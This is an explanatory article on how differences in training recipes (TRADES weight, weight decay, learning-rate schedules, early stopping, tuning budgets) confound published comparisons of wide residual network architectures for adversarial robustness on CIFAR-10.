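# How training recipes confound comparisons of network architectures for adversarial robustness

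## What an architecture comparison measures, and how the recipe gets in the way

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. Neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures but badly on pictures altered to fool them, even when a person cannot see the alteration. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as a data point that is "imperceptibly similar" to the original but makes the classifier return a wrong label. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving the right label despite such alterations.

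Some researchers try to make networks robust by training them differently, others by changing the architecture, meaning the number and width of the layers and the way they connect. Researchers can measure robust accuracy only on a trained network, so the score reflects both the architecture and the training. This makes it hard to tell from published scores which approach worked.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

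Nobody has an operational test for imperceptible similarity, so most experiments put a distance in its place. The usual choice is the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single number in the image. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels in colour, and the usual bound on it is 8/255. Each picture holds 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move every one of them by up to 8. (Some papers write 0.031, which is 8/255 rounded down.)

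Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem in the form that later work adopted:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image with label y from the data distribution D, δ is the perturbation, and ε is the bound on its size. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker looks for the perturbation within the bound that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), while the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation (the outer minimum).

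For a deep network the inner problem is too hard to solve exactly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. The attack starts from a random point within the bound and repeats the update

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(t)},\, y)\Big)$$

Each step moves every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss, then moves any value that has passed the bound back to it. In adversarial training, the trainer runs this attack on each batch of images and then updates the weights as usual on the perturbed batch. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 for training and up to 20 such steps for testing. The extra gradients require a lot of computation, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation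 as ordinary training.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack. PGD can fail to find a successful perturbation even when one exists, so the accuracy measured with it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on unaltered test images, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. A robust accuracy therefore means little without the name of the attack. The common strong test is now AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

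The main alternative to the loss above is TRADES, which comes from Zhang and colleagues. They split robust error into two parts: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes) that an allowed perturbation can carry them across. The loss has a term for each:

$$L_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

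CE is cross-entropy, f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much clean accuracy the trainer gives up for robustness. When they raised β from 1 to 5 on ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, without changing the architecture, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 44.68% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 87.01% to 81.72%.

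The loss is part of the training recipe, which is everything the trainer chooses other than the architecture. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update to guard against overfitting. The learning-rate schedule sets how large the updates are at each point in training; a common one starts at 0.1 and divides the rate by ten at two fixed epochs. Checkpoint selection is the choice of which saved set of weights to test. It matters because robust accuracy on test images often falls late in training, an effect that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still follows these conventions, with a bound of 8/255, the checkpoint that does best on validation images under PGD-10, and a final test with AutoAttack.

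### Wide residual networks

Most architecture comparisons on CIFAR-10 involve wide residual networks, which *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced for ordinary classification. A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which adds the result of its computation to its input. In the wide version, each block contains two 3×3 convolutions. The image goes through an initial convolution, three stages of n blocks each, an averaging step and a final classifying layer. The stages work at resolutions of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 and have 16k, 32k and 64k channels, where k is the width factor.

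The name WRN-d-k gives the depth d and the width factor k. Three stages of n blocks with two convolutions apiece make 6n layers. The initial convolution and one small convolution on the shortcut path of each stage account for the other four, so

$$n = \frac{d-4}{6}$$

and WRN-28-10, the usual baseline, has four blocks per stage.

A 3×3 convolution with c channels in and c channels out has 9c² weights. A network's parameter count therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks and to the square of the width, so doubling the width roughly quadruples it. The parameter counts for three popular networks in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) fit this pattern.

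| Network | n | k | n·k² | n·k² relative to WRN-28-10 | Parameters | Parameters relative to WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4 | 10 | 400 | 1.0 | 36M | 1.0 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 | 20 | 2,000 | 5.0 | 186M | 5.2 |
| WRN-70-16 | 11 | 16 | 2,816 | 7.0 | 267M | 7.4 |

The rule slightly underestimates the size of deep networks, mainly because the first block of each stage takes in fewer channels than it puts out and so has fewer weights than the rest. It is accurate enough to find pairs of nearly equal size and different shape, such as WRN-46-15 (1,575) and WRN-28-20 (1,600). By the same arithmetic, about three quarters of the weights are in the last stage, which has the most channels, so two networks with the same total can still differ considerably in how their capacity is distributed across stages.

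### Splitting a score into its parts

The recipe affects architecture comparisons because training does not reach the lowest possible value of the min-max objective. Mądry and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of perturbations, this minimum depends only on the architecture. But training uses 50,000 images instead of the full distribution, relies on an approximate attack and stops after a finite number of steps, so the final weights also depend on the recipe.

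A small model keeps the pieces apart. Let R be the robust accuracy of a network with architecture a and recipe r:

$$R_{ar} = \mu + A_a + T_r + (AT)_{ar} + e$$

μ is the average over all the combinations under study, A the effect of the architecture, T the effect of the recipe, (AT) their interaction and e the noise. A and T are what statisticians call main effects. Hardin, in *Two-Way ANOVA*, a set of course notes, defines a main effect as the difference between the mean for one level of a factor and the overall mean. So the effect of an architecture is its average score over the recipes in the table, minus μ. It always refers to some set of recipes, and with another set it may come out differently.

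Noise is the variation between runs that differ only by chance. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 ten times with the same settings and got 50.80% with a spread of ±0.23 points. Published gains are often small too. For example, the fast training method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* beats the best earlier fast method by 0.46 points, with a standard deviation of 0.20 over four runs.

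The recipe term confounds a comparison when the two networks differ in recipe as well as architecture. The figures below are invented and leave out noise and interaction.

*Invented example 1: robust accuracy (%)*

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 50 | 54 |
| Architecture B | 51 | 55 |

Suppose architecture B scores one point higher than architecture A when both use the same training recipe, and a new recipe adds four points to either one. A is an established baseline that scored 50 in its original paper with the old recipe. The paper introducing B trains it with the new recipe, gets 55, and reports a five-point gain for the architecture, although four of those points come from the recipe. The opposite mismatch is worse because it reverses the ranking. Someone who retrains A with the new recipe and compares its 54 with B's 51 under the old recipe will conclude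 that A is the better architecture by three points.

The recipe is a confounder in this example because it differs between the compared networks and itself changes robust accuracy. A recipe difference that doesn't affect robust accuracy can't produce the gap. Nor can a setting that both networks share, even one with a large effect, unless it affects them differently.

That last possibility is the interaction, and a second set of invented figures shows what it can do.

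*Invented example 2: robust accuracy (%)*

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 50 | 53 |
| Architecture B | 48 | 56 |

A leads by two points under the old recipe, but B leads by three under the new one. This could happen if B is the larger network and overfits without the new recipe's stronger weight decay. Averaged over the two recipes, B leads by half a point, which doesn't describe the result under either recipe. Training both networks with the same recipe removes the recipe effect, but which network wins still depends on the recipe chosen.

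Experiments have shown interactions between architecture and training recipe. Mądry and colleagues found that low-capacity networks could learn to classify well with ordinary training, but gave one fixed answer for every image when trained against PGD. How much a larger network gains therefore depends on the training. The recipe can also reverse the ranking of two architectures. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports results in which WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20 swap places under PGD-10 when weight decay changes.

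### How large the recipe term is, and which claims it threatens

Pang and colleagues compared the settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. They found three values of weight decay, batch sizes from 32 to 256 and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. Only two of the methods stopped training early. They then varied the settings one at a time. On WRN-34-10, switching between the lowest and highest of the three weight decay values changed robust accuracy by more than 7 points under PGD-10 and by nearly 6 under AutoAttack. They worried that researchers who rerun a rival training method with poor settings will blame the method for the poor result. The same reasoning applies to architectures.

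Measurements of decision boundaries support the same conclusion. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from 100 CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary, and the boundary's curvature for 50 images. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. However, they compared adversarial training with ordinary training, a difference about as large as it could be, so the result provides little evidence about two adversarial recipes that differ in weight decay or schedule.

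Researchers use architecture comparisons to support a few kinds of claims. The oldest is that more capacity improves robustness. Mądry and colleagues called capacity crucial for robustness. Gowal and colleagues, using one set of training defaults, got 52.91% robust accuracy from WRN-34-20 and 50.80% from WRN-28-10, a gain of about two points from a network with five times as many parameters.

Another claim is that deeper networks are more robust than wider ones of equal size. Gowal and colleagues report that WRN-46-15 is 0.96 points more robust than WRN-28-20, which has almost the same parameter count by the n·k² rule. Zagoruyko and Komodakis had argued nearly the reverse for ordinary accuracy, that widening a residual network improves it more than deepening does, so we cannot simply rely on results from standard training to support the claim about robustness.

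Some researchers also claim that one family of networks is more robust than another. Pang and colleagues trained several families with the same recipe. Under AutoAttack, DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, reached 51.58% accuracy, and ResNet-18 reached 48.51%. None of these gaps is much over three points, and changing only the weight decay moved WRN-34-10's accuracy by nearly twice that under the same attack.

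## Deciding what the compared networks should have in common

Two networks with the same number of parameters can differ twofold in the computation they need, and a training recipe that suits one may not suit the other. Anyone comparing architectures therefore has to decide how to match the networks in size, and whether to train both with one recipe or tune a recipe for each. Either decision can change which network appears more robust.

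### Matching parameters, FLOPs, time or memory

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, objected that studies of robust architectures rarely limit network size, which leaves it unclear where the robustness comes from. They worked under fixed parameter budgets. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, matched networks by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) needed to classify one image. Networks can also be matched by training time. Gowal and colleagues needed about five hours each to train WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20, the two networks on which they based their claim about depth.

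Matching parameters shows whether arranging the same number of weights differently makes a network more robust. Matching FLOPs shows which network is more robust for a given amount of computation per image, which matters to anyone running it on millions of images. Matching training time suits a lab with a fixed number of GPU hours, although the result may not carry over to other hardware. Memory use determines whether a network fits on a GPU. During training, much of that memory holds the layers' outputs, which the GPU keeps until it has computed the gradients.

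Simple arithmetic shows why these measures come apart. For a 3×3 convolution with c channels in and out, working on an image h pixels on a side,

$$\text{parameters} = 9c^2, \qquad \text{FLOPs} = 9c^2h^2, \qquad \text{stored outputs} = c\,h^2$$

where a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation. In WRN-28-10 this gives the following figures for a normal block of two convolutions (the first block of each stage is slightly different).

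| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Resolution | 32×32 | 16×16 | 8×8 |
| Parameters per block | 0.46M | 1.84M | 7.37M |
| FLOPs per block | 0.47G | 0.47G | 0.47G |
| Stored outputs per convolution | 163,840 | 81,920 | 40,960 |

The number of channels grows fourfold from stage 1 to stage 3, so a block has 16 times as many parameters. The height and width of the feature map each shrink to a quarter, so the network applies each weight at a sixteenth as many positions. A block therefore uses the same number of FLOPs in both stages.

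If all three stages have the same number of blocks n and the same width factor k, parameters and FLOPs both grow as n·k², so networks that match in one also match in the other. The counts in Huang, Lu and colleagues' paper confirm this, with about seven million parameters per billion FLOPs for both WRN-28-10 (36.5M parameters, 5.20G FLOPs) and WRN-70-16 (267M parameters, 38.8G FLOPs). WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 therefore match closely in parameters, FLOPs and training time, but not in memory. Stored outputs grow as n·k, which is 105 for the deeper network and 80 for the wider one, so the deeper one needs about 30% more memory for them.

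Parameter count and FLOPs are no longer proportional once a designer gives the stages different widths. With width factors W₁, W₂ and W₃ and equal numbers of blocks, parameters grow as W₁² + 4W₂² + 16W₃², but FLOPs grow as W₁² + W₂² + W₃². Narrowing the last stage slightly therefore frees enough parameters to widen the first stage a lot. The table gives three 28-layer networks, with every convolution counted.

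| Width factors by stage | Parameters | FLOPs | Stored outputs, relative to WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 11 | 35.7M | 3.3G | about 0.7 |
| 10, 10, 10 (WRN-28-10) | 36.5M | 5.2G | 1.0 |
| 20, 10, 9 | 36.7M | 10.0G | about 1.6 |

The last network does three times as much arithmetic as the first with almost the same number of parameters. If it were more robust, we could not tell from a parameter-matched comparison whether the new shape or the extra computation helped. A well-known comparison in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) has this problem because its reshaped network, WRN-34-R, has about the same number of parameters as its baseline but needs twice the FLOPs.

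Networks matched on FLOPs can likewise differ in parameter count. RobustResNet-A1, the smallest network that Huang, Lu and colleagues propose, needs about as many FLOPs as WRN-28-10 but has only 19.2M parameters, about half as many. This mismatch is less of a worry, because if the network with fewer parameters is more robust, extra parameters can't be the reason.

FLOP counts also predict running time poorly. *The Framework Tax* (2023) notes that they ignore how much of the work the hardware can do in parallel. A deep, narrow network has to run more layers one after another. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) gives cases in which two measures of efficiency rank the same models in opposite orders, and concludes that no single measure is enough.

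Equal FLOPs per image also don't guarantee equal training compute, which depends on how many images are used and how long training lasts. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted scaling laws to 238 training runs and found that the previous record run had used too large a network for its compute budget. A better balance of network size and data reached the same robustness with 20% fewer training FLOPs. A comparison at a fixed compute budget should therefore give the smaller network more training, since equal epochs would put it at a disadvantage.

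The safest practice is to match the networks on the measure that the claim is about and report the others. If the new network is higher on one of those other measures, a second baseline matched on that measure will show whether the difference explains the gain in robustness.

### One recipe for both, or one for each

Write R_ar again for the robust accuracy of architecture a with recipe r. A shared recipe estimates the first of these quantities, and separate tuning estimates the second:

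$$R_{Br} - R_{Ar} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{r} R_{Br} - \max_{r} R_{Ar}$$

The two comparisons can favor different networks. In the second invented example above, A leads by two points when both networks use the old recipe, but B leads by three when each uses whichever of the two recipes works better for it.

The best argument for a shared recipe is that only the architecture changes, so a difference in recipe cannot explain a gap in robustness. There is no hyperparameter search whose details could favour one architecture, and another lab can repeat the comparison exactly. A shared recipe also takes much less compute. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks, and trying three values of weight decay on each would have required more than 3,600 training runs. It also suits some people's needs, because they want to know what happens when they put a new network into an existing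 training pipeline and change nothing else.

A shared recipe can favor the network it was tuned on, which is usually the baseline. When Gowal and colleagues trained with extra images, they found that a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly, worked better than a stepwise one for networks larger than WRN-28-10. Choosing the schedule from experiments on smaller networks could therefore have handicapped the larger ones.

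Tuning each network separately avoids this. Claims that one architecture is more robust than another are normally about the robustness each can reach, and nobody would choose to deploy a network with settings that suit a different one. Huang, Lu and colleagues did this for activation functions, choosing a weight decay for each from three values before comparing them. But the result then depends on how well the researchers searched for settings. A network that gets twenty trials has an advantage over one that gets two, and researchers usually know their own network better than the baseline.

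If the budget allows, it's worth training each network with both of the recipes that the searches selected. This adds only two configurations, and the four scores show how much of the gap between the networks depends on the recipe.

### How the TRADES weight changes the effect of width

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, studied a case where the choice between shared and separate tuning matters. They noted that an image counts towards robust accuracy only if it passes two tests. The network must classify the unaltered image correctly, and no allowed perturbation may change its prediction:

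$$\text{robust} = \text{correct} \cap \text{stable}$$

They call the share of images that pass the second test "perturbation stability". An image that the network misclassifies the same way before and after the attack still counts as stable, so stability is usually well above robust accuracy.

The TRADES weight β (which Wu and colleagues write as λ) sets the balance between accuracy on clean inputs and robustness. Zhang and colleagues had used a weight of 6 for wide networks after tuning it on the smaller ResNet-18. Wu and colleagues trained WRN-34 at three widths with six values of β from 6 to 21, three times each, and tested the networks with PGD-20.

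| | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **β = 6** | | | |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 76.26 | 84.44 | 84.90 |
| Stability (%) | 69.33 | 68.27 | 67.25 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 47.81 | 54.45 | 54.18 |
| **Best β for each width** | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 73.78 | 81.59 | 82.21 |
| Stability (%) | 71.92 | 72.00 | 72.04 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 48.01 | 55.61 | 56.43 |

At β = 6, widening the network improved clean accuracy but reduced stability. From width 5 to width 10, the two effects roughly cancelled, and robust accuracy fell by 0.27 points, which is within the noise. With β tuned separately for each width, the width-10 network led by 0.82 points. Its best β was 18, three times the inherited value, which raised its robust accuracy by 2.25 points. At their best β, all three networks had almost the same stability, about 72%, so the remaining benefit of width came from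 clean accuracy.

A wide network fits the clean images more easily, so its clean loss falls further, while its predictions become more sensitive to small changes in the input. A fixed β then gives too little weight to stability. Wu and colleagues proposed to correct this automatically with width adjusted regularization. They tuned β on a very narrow network and recorded the ratio ζ of clean loss to robustness penalty at the end of training. When training a wider network, they updated β at each step to keep the ratio near ζ:

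$$\beta_t = \max\Big(\beta_{t-1} + 0.1\,\big(\zeta - \ell_{\mathrm{clean}}/\ell_{\mathrm{robust}}\big),\; 0\Big)$$

If the penalty is too large compared with the clean loss, the ratio drops below ζ and β rises. On WRN-34-10, the method settled at β = 16.43 and reached 56.46%, practically the same as with the manual search. It took 50 GPU hours, including 18 for the narrow network, while the six manual runs took 192.

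The claim that a fixed weight can make a wider network worse is weaker than it looks, because in Wu and colleagues' tests the wider network fell behind only under PGD. They also used three other attacks, C&W, FAB and Square. At the inherited weight, β = 6, the network of width 10 beat the one of width 5 by 0.55 to 0.88 points under all three. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the wider network was also behind only under PGD. Tuning the weight increased the lead on CIFAR-10 under the other three attacks to between 1.16 and 1.51 points, so the inherited weight had understated the benefit of width even where it didn't reverse the ranking.

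The size of the correction also depends on the rest of the recipe. With adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, WRN-34-10 scored 59.01% at β = 6, 59.34% at 12 and 58.72% at 18. This recipe already gave 73.95% stability at β = 6, so raising β could add little. Under AutoAttack, Wu and colleagues report 54.73% for their method and 53.08% for standard TRADES on WRN-34-10. But they took the second figure from a public leaderboard and used a different learning-rate schedule for their own network, so we can't credit the whole difference to β.

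### How far the theory supports the finding

To explain the drop in stability, Wu and colleagues proved that for a fully connected network of width m and depth H, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(mH). A large gradient means that a small change to the image can change the loss a lot. The proof uses neural tangent kernel theory, which describes networks so wide that training hardly moves the weights from their random starting values.

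This is weak support. An upper limit that rises with width doesn't show that the gradient itself rises, and the result doesn't involve β, although the claim is about networks trained with the same β. The result also holds only for perturbations far smaller than those used in practice. They must be smaller than c/(H⁶(log m)³) for some small constant c, which is about 2×10⁻¹² for 34 layers of 640 units even if c is 1. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 moves each colour value by 0.03.

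Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, derived a different bound for the same kind of network. With L for depth and o for the number of outputs, sensitivity is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{L^3m/o}\;e^{-m/L^3} + 1$$

This grows with width until m = L³/2 and then falls towards a constant. They also proved that width helps two-layer networks early in training when the weights move a lot. However, their results concern the average response to random perturbations, which may differ from the response to an attack. If we take the formula literally, the turning point for 34 layers is nearly 20,000 units, so in a network of ordinary width the quantity would still be growing with width.

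The better evidence for Wu and colleagues' explanation is their own measurement of the largest input gradient over the attack steps, which was generally larger in wider networks throughout adversarial training. Huang, Wang and colleagues also found that sensitivity increased with width, but proposed narrowing the last stage instead of raising β. In a comparison that holds β at 6, researchers could therefore credit a reshaped network with a gain that the baseline might have got from a better β.

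### Reporting and equalising the search

Unequal tuning can distort a comparison of architectures, as research on language models shows. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis and colleagues tuned several architectures with the same automatic tuner. They found that the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, outperformed newer designs that were thought to be better.

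The amount of tuning can matter even when both sides get the same amount. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, ran 50 random trials each for logistic regression and a convolutional network on a text classification task. With fewer than ten trials, logistic regression had the higher expected score, and with more the convolutional network did. They recommend reporting the expected best validation score for every number of trials n. With N results sorted from lowest to highest, the estimate is

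$$\hat{E}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\tfrac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\tfrac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the i-th result is the best of n random draws. The researcher can compute the curve from the trials already run.

Applying the formula to Wu and colleagues' six TRADES results gives an idea of what it adds. (These are test scores from a fixed grid, so the example only illustrates the method.)

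| Expected best robust accuracy (%) | 1 trial | 2 trials | 6 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-5 | 55.27 | 55.45 | 55.56 |
| WRN-34-10 | 55.65 | 56.03 | 56.30 |
| Lead of the wider network | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The wider network gains more from tuning, so its lead roughly doubles between one trial and six. The formula allows the same setting to come up twice, so the last column is slightly below the best scores found. Tang and colleagues re-examined this estimator in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) and also stressed that a small tuning budget can make a small model look better than a large one.

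Networks given the same number of trials can use different amounts of GPU time. One run took 20 GPU hours at width 5 and 32 at width 10, so six runs of the wider network take 192 hours, enough for nine runs of the narrower one. Matching either the number of trials or the GPU hours is defensible if the researcher states which was matched.

Even a large hyperparameter search can mislead if it covers the wrong settings. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021), Cooper, Lu and colleagues trained VGG16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers. When they tuned only the learning rate, plain gradient descent beat the Adam optimiser. When they also tuned a constant in Adam called ε, the difference disappeared. They call this hyperparameter deception. Confidence intervals don't protect against it, because they measure only the variation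 between runs within the chosen search range. Cooper and colleagues' defence is to accept a conclusion only if no search within a stated time limit could have supported the opposite one. This standard is demanding for adversarial training, but a later version of the work, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), also advises researchers to say how they chose the ranges, which anyone can do.

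Researchers should also check the range of values they search, and extend it before comparing networks if the best value is at the edge. Wu and colleagues repeated their experiment with the ordinary adversarial training loss, adding a weight that equals 1 in the original version, and tried weights up to 2. Widths 1 and 5 did best at 1.25 and 1.75, but width 10 did best at 2, the end of the range. It reached 55.78% there, compared with 50.12% at the original weight. A higher weight might have improved it further, so the search may have favoured the narrower networks.

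### Transferring settings from small networks to large ones

Tuning on a small network and scaling the settings up by rule would make separate tuning practical. The best-known method is maximal update parametrization (μP), which scales the learning rate and the size of the initial weights with the network's width so that the best settings stay roughly the same. Yang and colleagues developed it for this purpose in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), they tuned a 40-million-parameter language model and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion parameters, and the search took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

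Theoretical work, including *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), now supports transferring settings across width, but the transfer is exact only for infinitely wide networks. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) shows that at width n the best setting is off by an amount of order 1/n, so a very narrow network is a poor guide. It is less clear whether weight decay, which has a large effect on robust accuracy, transfers. *Towards Guided Descent* lists it among the settings that do, while *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent findings that μP works mainly early in training unless the trainer also adjusts weight decay.

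Learning rates are harder to transfer across depth than across width. *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (2025) describes a proof by Jelassi and colleagues that in plain ReLU networks the largest usable learning rate under μP falls with depth as L^(−3/2). If that held for wide residual networks, going from 28 to 46 layers would require halving the learning rate, and using one rate for both would bias the comparison. Residual connections may weaken the effect, but recent experiments on vision transformers also suggest that the right learning rate depends on depth. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a learning rate tuned with μP on a small 12-layer network worked well on ImageNet for models of similar depth, but not for a much deeper one. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives rules for scaling both width and depth and tests them on networks from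 256 units wide and 4 layers deep up to 2,048 wide and 32 deep.

These methods address ordinary training, which has no robustness penalty. Wu and colleagues' rule for β accounts for that penalty, but only across width. When comparing deep and wide networks, it is therefore best to centre a short search on the transferred settings for each full-size network, with at least one run on each side.

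## Weight decay, learning-rate schedules, stopping and weight averaging

Most of the evidence on how these settings affect robust accuracy comes from two 2020 studies in which researchers changed one setting at a time and retrained. Pang and colleagues worked mainly with ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10. Gowal and colleagues used WRN-28-10 as their baseline and trained more than 150 networks. By default, both teams used CIFAR-10, a perturbation bound of 8/255, ordinary adversarial training with ten-step PGD, batches of 128 images, an initial learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴.

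| | Pang and colleagues | Gowal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | 110 epochs | 200 epochs |
| Learning rate divided by ten at | epochs 100 and 105 | epochs 100 and 150 |
| Runs per setting | usually one | two, keeping the better on validation images |
| Checkpoint tested | best under PGD-10 | best under PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images |
| Final test | PGD-10 and AutoAttack | parts of AutoAttack plus a further attack, MultiTargeted |

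The final tests are similar enough to compare, because Gowal and colleagues' mixture of attacks gave scores within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's on two public networks. Gowal and colleagues also repeated most experiments with 500,000 extra training images labelled by a separate classifier.

Of the 21 methods in Pang and colleagues' survey, nine used a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴, eight used 5×10⁻⁴ and four used 1×10⁻⁴. Initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3. One method first lowered the rate 30% of the way through training, while TRADES lowered it at epoch 75 and stopped training at epoch 76. Pang and colleagues estimate that switching between the TRADES settings and those of Rice and colleagues can change robust accuracy by about five points.

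Some later work uses similar values. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) uses Gowal and colleagues' schedule with a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, and *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses the same decay. But *The Shape of Events* (2026) adversarially trains its ResNet-34 for 50 epochs with a different optimiser (AdamW), a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴ and a cosine schedule.

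### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images can fall as training continues, which is called robust overfitting. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off. Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, with learning-rate drops at epochs 100 and 150. The network reached 56.8% robust accuracy under PGD-10 shortly after the first drop but fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although its training loss had kept falling. The decline was 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 points on ImageNet, where the perturbation bound was 4/255.

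The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that does best on held-out images. It can be worth as much as a new training method. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to completion, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best to 49.4%. They also stopped ordinary adversarial training at its best checkpoint and got 57.7% on WRN-28-10, against the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had published for TRADES. (With early stopping on both sides, Gowal and colleagues still found TRADES about a point ahead.)

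Rice and colleagues chose these checkpoints by their accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the scores. They found that choosing with 1,000 held-out training images works almost as well. On ResNet-18, the checkpoint chosen this way scored 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the one chosen on the test images.

Widening a wide residual network did not eliminate robust overfitting, since the gap between the best and the final checkpoint remained large at every width. The best checkpoints became more robust as the network widened. The final checkpoints instead followed the "double descent" curve known from ordinary training, in which the error rises over some range of widths before it falls again. Within that range, a wider network can look worse at the end of training even though its best checkpoint is better. Two papers that compare the same pair of widths could therefore disagree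 about which is more robust only because one of them used early stopping.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, suggest why the decline follows the drop in learning rate. They treat adversarial training as a game between the trainer and the attacker. A lower rate lets the trainer fit the training images more closely, but the attack gets no stronger. The network then memorises features that help on the training images but fail on new images under attack. Wang, Li and colleagues restore the balance by either regularising the trainer or strengthening the attack, and they report no robust overfitting even after very long training.

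*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for BETA-AT, a method in which the attacker and the trainer optimise different objectives. BETA-AT's last and best checkpoints perform about equally well on CIFAR-10. With such a method, the stopping rule would no longer confound a comparison of two architectures, provided the method works equally well for both.

### The schedule and the length of training

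Gowal and colleagues compared their stepwise schedule with two smooth ones and then varied the training length. The table gives robust accuracy for WRN-28-10.

| | CIFAR-10 only (%) | With extra images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Schedule** | | |
| Stepwise | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| Cosine | 47.49 | 57.87 |
| Exponential | 47.73 | 56.56 |
| **Length, stepwise schedule** | | |
| 50 epochs | 47.25 | – |
| 100 epochs | 49.89 | 53.20 |
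| 200 epochs | 50.80 | 57.37 |
| 400 epochs | 50.16 | 58.41 |
| 800 epochs | – | 56.98 |

Without extra images, the cosine schedule lowered robustness by 3.3 points. Rice and colleagues also found that smoother schedules still led to robust overfitting, and that none matched the best checkpoint of the stepwise schedule, whose sudden drop in the learning rate produces a brief peak in robustness. A researcher who trains a new architecture with a cosine schedule taken from ordinary training, then compares it with a published stepwise baseline, may therefore put the new architecture at a disadvantage of about three points.

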